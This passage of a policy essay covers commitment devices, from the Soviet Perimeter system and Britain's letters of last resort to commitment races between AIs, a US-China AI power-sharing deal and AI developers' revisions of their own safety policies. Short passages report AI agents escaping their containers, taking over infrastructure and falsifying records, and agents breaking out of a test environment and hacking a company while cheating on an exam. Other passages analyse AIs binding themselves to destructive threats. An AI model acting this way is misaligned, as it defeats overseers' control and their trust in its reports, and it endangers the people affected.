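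According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning network reported an attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command that made a launch possible. They would then wait for proof of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

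The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the military's central command post. Perimeter would then fire rockets that transmitted the launch order by radio to the missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

Accounts differ on whether the reserve post needed people. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the newspaper article that made the system public, wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin told them that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button, though the system was switched on only in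 a crisis. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed that automatic trigger, but a Soviet marshal had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

Other officials disagreed too. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), one general said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic triggers because the triggers were too dangerous and unreliable, while several interviewees said one was in place for use in a crisis.

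Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss switching on an automatic mode in a period of danger and telling the enemy about it. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated in this mode. Documents are better evidence than conflicting memories, so Perimeter probably never worked without a human decision. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

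If those officers had to decide, the Soviet Union had only moved the temptation not to retaliate from the Kremlin to a bunker, where a few people would have known that their country was already in ruins. Perimeter helped to ensure that they could retaliate, but it did not force them to.

There were good reasons to keep people involved. In September 1983, Soviet satellites showed several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation and reported a false alarm. Perimeter would have responded only to actual explosions, but even an explosion can be an accident. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single one, which they could not have done with a machine that nobody could overrule.

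The United States gave more people the authority to launch. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### A secret device deters no one

When the Soviets tested Perimeter on November 13, 1984, American intelligence saw only two missile launches forty minutes apart. The first missile had relayed a launch order to the second. Even after Blair's article appeared, other specialists thought his account unlikely, though possible, according to The Independent. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had helped perfect Perimeter, told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

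The secret system may still have made the Soviet Union safer by giving its leaders less reason to fire at the first alarm. Leaders who believe that their missiles can be launched without them can wait for proof of an attack.

Britain has confirmed that its own arrangement exists but keeps the contents secret. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine that carries the country's nuclear missiles. Each submarine's commander keeps the letter in a safe inside another safe, Forces News reports. He opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed Britain and its government. One test is said to be whether he can still pick up BBC Radio 4, according to Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*.

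The letter is thought to tell the commander either to retaliate, hold his fire, put himself under an ally's command, or use his own judgment. Officials destroy the old letters unread when a prime minister leaves office. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, asked the Ministry of Defence about the options after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader. The ministry said it had no information on them.

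A prime minister who writes "retaliate" will be dead when the time comes to carry out the order, and so can't be tempted to withdraw it. But nothing forces a prime minister to write it. Someone who thinks retaliation monstrous can order the commander to hold his fire, and Britain's enemies will be just as afraid as long as the order stays secret. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, James Callaghan, who left office in 1979, is the only former prime minister to have said what he favoured, and he favoured retaliation as a last resort, though he would have regretted it.

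The commander must also choose to obey a government that no longer exists. The order may not come from its last prime minister, because nobody can replace a letter while the submarine is at sea. Naval Gazing (2026) reports that Tony Blair was annoyed in 1997 to learn that one submarine had left port with his predecessor's letter.

The letters therefore bind Britain to very little, but they leave its enemies unsure whether it would retaliate. Even an uncertain threat deters them, because retaliation would do so much damage. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 by destroying Britain and lose 1,000 if a submarine fired back. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of retaliation, its expected loss is 250, far more than the 10 it would gain.

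Doubt weakens a promise more than it weakens a threat. In the earlier example of cooperation, an agent gave up 1 by sparing the weak and gained 2 if a stronger agent spared it. If the stronger agent has only a one-in-four chance of keeping its word, its promise is worth at most 0.5, so the weaker agent shouldn't give up 1 for it. A pact to spare the weak therefore needs much better evidence of commitment than nuclear deterrence does.

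### Chicken, and the advantage of committing first

So far only one side has tried to bind itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second swerves | Second drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

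Each driver wants to drive straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will drive straight. So if one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other should swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. Either driver can do this, so each wants to do it first.

Now suppose each driver has to decide before he can see whether the other still has a wheel. Let *q* be the probability that the other has already thrown his away, and suppose that two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve. Throwing the wheel away is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*, on average, and keeping it is worth −*q*, so throwing it away is better whenever *q* is less than 1/10. If both drivers put the chance at 5%, both throw their wheels away and crash.

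### Commitment races between AIs

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AIs could end up in the same position. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will threaten a victim who seems likely to give in. It will also give in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. Each of two such agents therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

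As with the updateless agents that Soto discussed, an agent wins the race by committing before it learns about its opponent, and it doesn't have to be the first to act. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. Economists have proposed several definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

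Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and the second has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI two-thirds, because each then gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI has bound itself to fight for two-thirds and the second for half, they will go to war even though each thinks it is only asking for its fair share.

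Even if people rarely make devastating threats or fight to the death over them, Kokotajlo argues that AIs might, because people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI may only need to alter its code. He also expects AIs to be able to prove their commitments more easily. He isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the possible harm warrants much more attention.

In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who has committed first. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and they get nothing if they disagree. One binds itself to demand $6. The other thinks $5 each is fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. If agents know that others will respond this way, they gain nothing by rushing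 to make greedy commitments.

This also makes honest disagreements less destructive. If the second AI thinks the first deserves half the resource and the first demands two-thirds, the second should accept with a probability slightly below 3/4, so they would fight about a quarter of the time instead of always.

But the agent that rejects the $6 demand gives up a certain $4 when its opponent can no longer back down. It is carrying out a threat at a loss, so it must already be able to bind itself just by deciding to. According to Yudkowsky's functional decision theory, a rational agent can do this. The reply shows that agents who reason this way, and know that the others do too, have no reason to race to commit first. It is less reassuring about the case that worries Kokotajlo, in which an early AI commits before it has understood the argument.

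### Making a clash cheaper without changing who wins

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to handle their disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

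In one example from the agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree in advance to keep the same demands but, if the talks fail, to fight for control without the device. If the device would leave both with nothing and the fight would leave each with 30% on average, each gains from the agreement without lowering its demand.

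They could also simulate the war and accept the result. The agenda mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. But just as a defeated champion's army could still attack, the loser of a simulated war could still start a real one. The agreement is useful only if both sides can bind themselves to respect the result.

An AI could also protect itself by acquiring a surrogate goal. Suppose somebody might threaten its factories. The AI could build a successor that also cares about a worthless pile of rocks, and that gives in to threats against the rocks exactly as often as it would to threats against the factories. If the rocks are slightly easier to blow up, a threatener will target them instead. If the successor then refuses to give in and the threat is carried out, only the rocks are destroyed.

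Agents may still refuse such arrangements, because making conflict less harmful can lead the other side to demand more. An AI that would demand 50% if it expected failed negotiations to lead to a real war might demand 60% if it expected only a simulated one. The other side would then have a reason to refuse the arrangement. The two sides may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fight over which to adopt.

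In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would choose the same arrangement for its own benefit, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The agents must commit independently, and they must not expect agents that refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against those that accept it. Each must also be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, which is easiest for programs that can read each other's code. The agenda aims to find out which of these conditions agents could do without.

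The agenda also warns that humans or early AIs may accidentally rule out the option. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments, and has found them mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. Some promising theorems support the idea, but it has not yet been tested among powerful agents.

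### Do threats help the weak?

Being able to make binding threats does little to support a rule of sparing the weak, and can make the rule less valuable to them. Kavka notes that a small country may deter a large one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. But this works only if the small country can do serious damage, and the agents that most need the cooperation argument can't do that.

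The pact already penalizes agents that prey on the weak, because a stronger agent will not spare them. This penalty is credible whenever the stronger agent gains by taking what the other has. To deter more strongly, the stronger agent would have to threaten something worse than destruction and bind itself to carry out the threat at a loss. Even that would not deter an agent that knew it was the strongest.

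An agent that can bind itself to spare the weak can also bind itself to spare them only if they hand over three-quarters of what they have. If every member of the pact does this, each gives up only a quarter as much by sparing others and gains a quarter as much from being spared. With *c* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.5, the condition *p·b* > *c* holds in exactly the same cases as before. The pact could therefore survive widespread extortion, but the weak would keep only a quarter of what it had seemed to offer them.

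Threats also make misunderstandings more dangerous. Suppose two superintelligences have bound themselves to slightly different versions of the pact. If each has promised only to spare those who keep its version, both can still ignore the mismatch and make peace when they meet. But if each has also bound itself to punish anyone who breaks its version, they have to fight.

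## A power-sharing deal between the United States and China: binding oneself before the winner is known

The United States and China can talk to each other, unlike the minds in Alexander's story, which had to bargain with imagined partners because they couldn't reach real ones. Each country also has reason to fear that the other will be first to build AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control whatever anyone else does. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

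Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers whether the United States and China should agree now to share what the winner would get. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Forethought is a research group that studies how society should prepare for very rapid AI progress.

### Why both would sign

In Forethought's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. The winner of the race will have 10,000 and the loser 1, and both countries agree that each has an even chance of winning. Forethought assumes that they care about the order of magnitude of what they end up with, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of *r* units is then log₁₀ *r*, which is 0 for 1 unit, 2 for 100 and 4 for 10,000. Without a deal, each country can expect

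½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is the value of having 100 units for certain. If they agree to split the resources equally, each will have 5,000, with a value of about 3.7. Each should therefore prefer the deal by a wide margin.

This is the cooperation argument with two parties who know each other. Under an equal split, the winner gives up 4 − 3.7 = 0.3 and the loser gains 3.7, about twelve times as much. A country should want the equal split if it thinks its chance of losing is above 7.5%.

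The size of the gain depends on how quickly the value of each extra unit of resources falls. If value grew with the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and the deal would still be attractive. If every unit were worth the same, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and neither country would gain by sharing. The paperclip-maker had the same reason to refuse the pact. That reason seems weaker here, because a government presumably cares much more about keeping its country than about doubling an enormous empire.

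### Why the gain shrinks

If the United States has a chance *p* of winning, it will accept no less than 10⁴ᵖ units, and China will accept no less than 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The rest of the 10,000 units is the gain from making a deal.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
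| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Forethought proves that waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal even when one side is ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and the gain from a deal now is 8,409 units. If next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%, the gain from waiting will be 9,353 or 6,016 units respectively, for an average of 7,685.

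The United States, as the favourite, may still want to wait. If the two countries always divide the gain equally, it gets 5,789 units by signing today. If it waits, it will get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at 6,091. But China loses more from the delay than the United States gains, so China can offer better terms for signing now. Both would rather sign today for a split of 6,100 to 3,900 than wait a year.

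The real odds are probably uneven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, though nobody knows how to turn that into a probability of winning. The example also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. They could disagree a good deal and still accept an equal split, as long as neither thinks its own chance of winning is above 92.5%.

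### Why the winner would break the deal

A country will be tempted to break the deal once it is far enough ahead to take everything. Keeping the deal leaves the country with 5,000 units, and breaking it leaves the country with 10,000. Sanctions and a bad reputation would do little to deter a country that nobody could resist.

A deal this valuable could be worth signing even if a country strongly doubted that its rival would honor it. Suppose a country would keep its own word but thinks its rival would do so only with probability *k*. Signing is then worth ½ × 3.7 + ½ × *k* × 3.7, which is more than 2 whenever *k* is above about 8%. But this assumes that signing doesn't affect who wins. If keeping to the terms slowed the honest country and cut its chance of winning to 30%, *k* would have to be above 34%. And if nothing binds the winner, *k* is close to zero.

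States have long faced this problem. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why they may fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, since each has an incentive to mislead the other. Or a state that is growing stronger may be unable to bind itself not to use that strength later. Its rival may then attack while it still can, even if it never expects to be invaded, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the other is stronger. This can happen even if the two understand each other's motives perfectly.

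*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose two states dispute land that yields 100 a year. The winner of a war would get all the land, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning today and an 80% chance from next year.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. If the declining state waits, the rising state could expect 80% of 80, or 64 a year, from fighting, so it will accept no less than 64. That would leave the declining state with 36, so it attacks now. Even an offer of the whole 100 in the first year wouldn't stop the attack, unless the declining state gave next year less than about 69% of the weight it gives this year.

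Yet both would do better with a permanent split of 60 for the declining state and 40 for the rising one. The rising state can expect only 24 a year from a war today, so it would gladly promise to accept 40. But next year it will be able to get 64, and nothing will hold it to that promise.

For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. Here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.2. With the same losses from war, a shift of 25 percentage points or less would not lead to fighting.

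Fearon finds this reasoning in July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

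If war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, Powell's condition fails even when a rival goes from certain defeat to certain victory. Nuclear weapons should therefore make a full-scale preventive war over AI unattractive, and the weaker country would then have to accept whatever terms the winner offered. But it might be able to sabotage the leader's data centres with much less destruction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the race and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

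### Growing in step

The two countries could try to prevent a large shift in power. Forethought suggests that they grow in proportion, with each retaliating if the other exceeds its agreed share. This would work only if each could see what the other has, neither could win with one sudden move, and both cared enough about the future. They might also agree to stay vulnerable to sabotage, so that a country would need a much larger lead before it could safely cheat.

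A country can retaliate against cheating only if it survives it. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. How often they expect to meet makes no difference, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. If AI progress can turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, a country may notice its rival's violation too late to retaliate.

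A country that is pulling ahead could also give away part of what makes it strong. In traditional European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make gains too, and Fearon points out that this gave those rivals less reason to attack. The equivalent would be sharing advanced AI or developing it jointly, which Forethought also discusses.

In Forethought's example, fear of losing is a reason to make a deal, but in Washington it has mostly been a reason to try to widen the lead. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead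 over China would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

### Checking what the other side has

The SALT and START nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections. Missile silos are hard to hide, but Forethought worries that the technologies that matter most in an AI race could be easy to build up in secret. An inspector who counts data centres may learn little about how capable their software is.

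An honest state can also harm itself by proving its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, partly because Japan had much better intelligence. Japan might have got a settlement by convincing the Russians of its strength, but Fearon notes that explaining its war plans would have risked spoiling them. A country that showed inspectors its best AI model might also show them how to copy it.

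Forethought hopes advanced AI could confirm that a country is complying without revealing anything else. This would remove much of the difficulty, but the countries would need it to work early in the race, before anyone had tested it under pressure.

### AI systems that hold their builder to the terms

Each country could hand some of its forces to an AI built to retaliate against cheating, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Unlike the Soviet Dead Hand, which could respond only with nuclear war, this AI could answer a small violation with a small penalty. A country could also install a system that would damage the country itself if its leaders broke the deal. In Forethought's example, a system able to destroy just over half of the winner's 10,000 units would be enough to deter cheating, because a winner that cheated would be left with less than the 5,000 units it could have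 had by sharing.

But the other country has to know that the system does what its builder claims, and Forethought concedes that this is the verification problem again, "just one layer removed". A hidden override would make the arrangement worthless. Even without one, a country that pulled far ahead would have newer and better AI than the system protecting the deal, and might use it to disable that system.

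The builder also has to trust the system. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek translation of Trager's Foreign Affairs article, describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their containers in spring 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and falsified records of what they had done. A government would be reckless to give a similar system the power to punish it.

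The two countries could instead build a single enforcer, an impartial military force run by AI systems that both had helped design. A human force this strong would be the biggest prize anyone could capture, but Forethought thinks AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof. But the force would have to stay stronger than either country throughout the race, so both would have to keep supplying it with their best technology.

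A more modest deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth, and that provision may have made agreement possible. But whichever country is stronger at renewal will get the better terms, so an expiry date gives both a reason to race to be stronger by then.

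Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not. The methods support one another. For example, slower and more balanced growth would give inspectors more time, and better inspection would make the AI enforcers easier to trust. But almost all of the methods depend on each country being able to see inside the other's AI programme, which neither can do now.

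### How the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended

The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately kept themselves vulnerable to each other's missiles by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. If one of them could shoot down the other's missiles, it could attack without fearing retaliation. They therefore limited their missile defences to two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each.

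Both sides relied on satellites to check compliance. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviets were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, and then agreed to dismantle the radar. The violation gave neither side a decisive lead, and the treaty survived it.

Article XV allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended in June 2002. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it would no longer be bound by START II, an agreement to ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

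The United States broke no promise, because it used an exit that the treaty provided. But the treaty lasted while the two sides were near equals and ended a decade after the Soviet collapse had left the United States far stronger. Fearon and Powell's reasoning would lead one to expect this, although a single case can't show that the shift in power was the cause. Leaving out Article XV would have made little difference, since no court could have forced the United States to stay.

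Six months' warning was tolerable in 2001 because missile defences take years to build and no American system could have stopped Russia's thousands of warheads. In AI, six months is about the entire lead that ChinaTalk estimates.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. The last such talks were two years earlier, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Both governments also said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by it.

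A White House fact sheet from the leaders' September summit in Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement that gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

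The dialogue was due to take place in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

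Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the talks, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

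It is hard to say what would count as breaking such an agreement. One open question, raised on Centrum.cz, is whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more, but the governments have published few details about it.

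It also conflicts with Forethought's most ambitious remedy. An AI system that punishes cheating binds a government only if its leaders can't stop the system, but the two presidents have agreed that humans must be able to stop AI from taking major military action. They have good reason, as the false alarm of 1983 showed. A deal enforced by AI would therefore have to rely on non-military penalties, or the leaders would have to give up the one principle on military AI that they share.

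Military contacts are also growing. Officials from the two countries met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters at sea. Beijing had announced a memorandum on preventing accidents after the September summit, but it was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

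None of these agreements divides future resources or limits how powerful either country's AI may become. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that experts in China suspect distrust is too deep for a bold accord on AI. Trager also sees little hope for a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, and proposes an international body to set standards instead. Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could help each country learn a little more about the other's AI, and any later deal would need that knowledge.

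## AI developers: promises to the public and to their own models

The companies that build advanced AI have also promised restraint, mostly in rules that they wrote themselves and can rewrite. They are tempted to break or change those rules when they could train or sell a more powerful model but the safeguards they promised aren't ready and their rivals aren't waiting.

| What might hold a company to its word | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
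|---|---|---|
| A policy it has published | The company | Criticism |
| A charter or trust that gives other people a vote | Whoever can amend the charter | The voters can block the decision |
| A contract | The parties, if they agree | The other party can sue |
| A statute | The legislature | Fines or court orders |
| Reputation | Nobody, directly | Staff, customers or investors may leave |

California's SB 53 gives published policies some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that penalty is too small to outweigh the gain from a major new model. Developers may also change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons.

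AI developers tend to keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to help it meet its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes further and can change as the company's practices do.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

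Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for models that had more dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

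By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times. The changelog in the July edition covers all eight revisions. The following changes matter most here.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but doubled the interval between full rounds of tests to six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests |
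| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security had to stop | They added little to the risk at that level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
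| 3.1, April 2026 | Stated that it might still pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear |

Some of these changes followed lapses or came just before a deadline. In its list of versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late under the first policy, and that the second policy lengthened the interval between tests. Version 2.2 relaxed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first put that standard into effect. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and a promise is worth less if the person making it can change it that way.

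Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went much further, and it explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. And no single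 company could put in place some of the safeguards that future models might need. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible".

These are serious reasons for flexibility. Strotz thought uncertainty was why people precommit so little, and few companies have faced more of it than an AI developer writing rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. The argument about rivals is a less convincing reason for changing course, because a promise to pause whatever rivals did could only be tested when rivals kept going.

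By its own account, Anthropic rewrote the policy before this test arrived. In Strotz's terms, it gave up the best plan and chose the best one it expected to follow. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't honour. They are right about honesty, but the rewrite also means that the original promise had not bound the company.

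### Ropes that the sailor holds himself

People disagreed afterwards about what the promise had been. The online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold the company to it.

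Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The trust can advise against a change but can't block one, unlike Ulysses's crew, who had orders to ignore him when he asked to be untied.

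The trust does have a veto when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Both the board and the trust must approve the report that makes this case. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand an outside review of any such report, and it must approve the reviewers. But all of these powers are in the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust, so they have the same weakness as Charles II's procedures for repaying his lenders.

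Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with conditional commitments.

- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
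- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

No commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the case people worry about most. The second commitment is also hard to trigger. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors and is 90% sure that each one is careful, independently of the others. The chance that all five are careful is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is too low to count as strong evidence that they are.

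If every developer adopted the same rule, they might all be careful, or they might just as easily all carry on while waiting for evidence about the others. OpenAI had already reserved some flexibility of this kind in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk did not increase.

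Anthropic credits the policy, in its stricter form, with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Nonbinding goals can work too. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of its new public goals, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. But that goal did not require Anthropic to stop training anything while its competitors moved ahead.

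### Pauses that nobody had promised

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam. OpenAI also found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had required safeguards for such models during development as well as before release.

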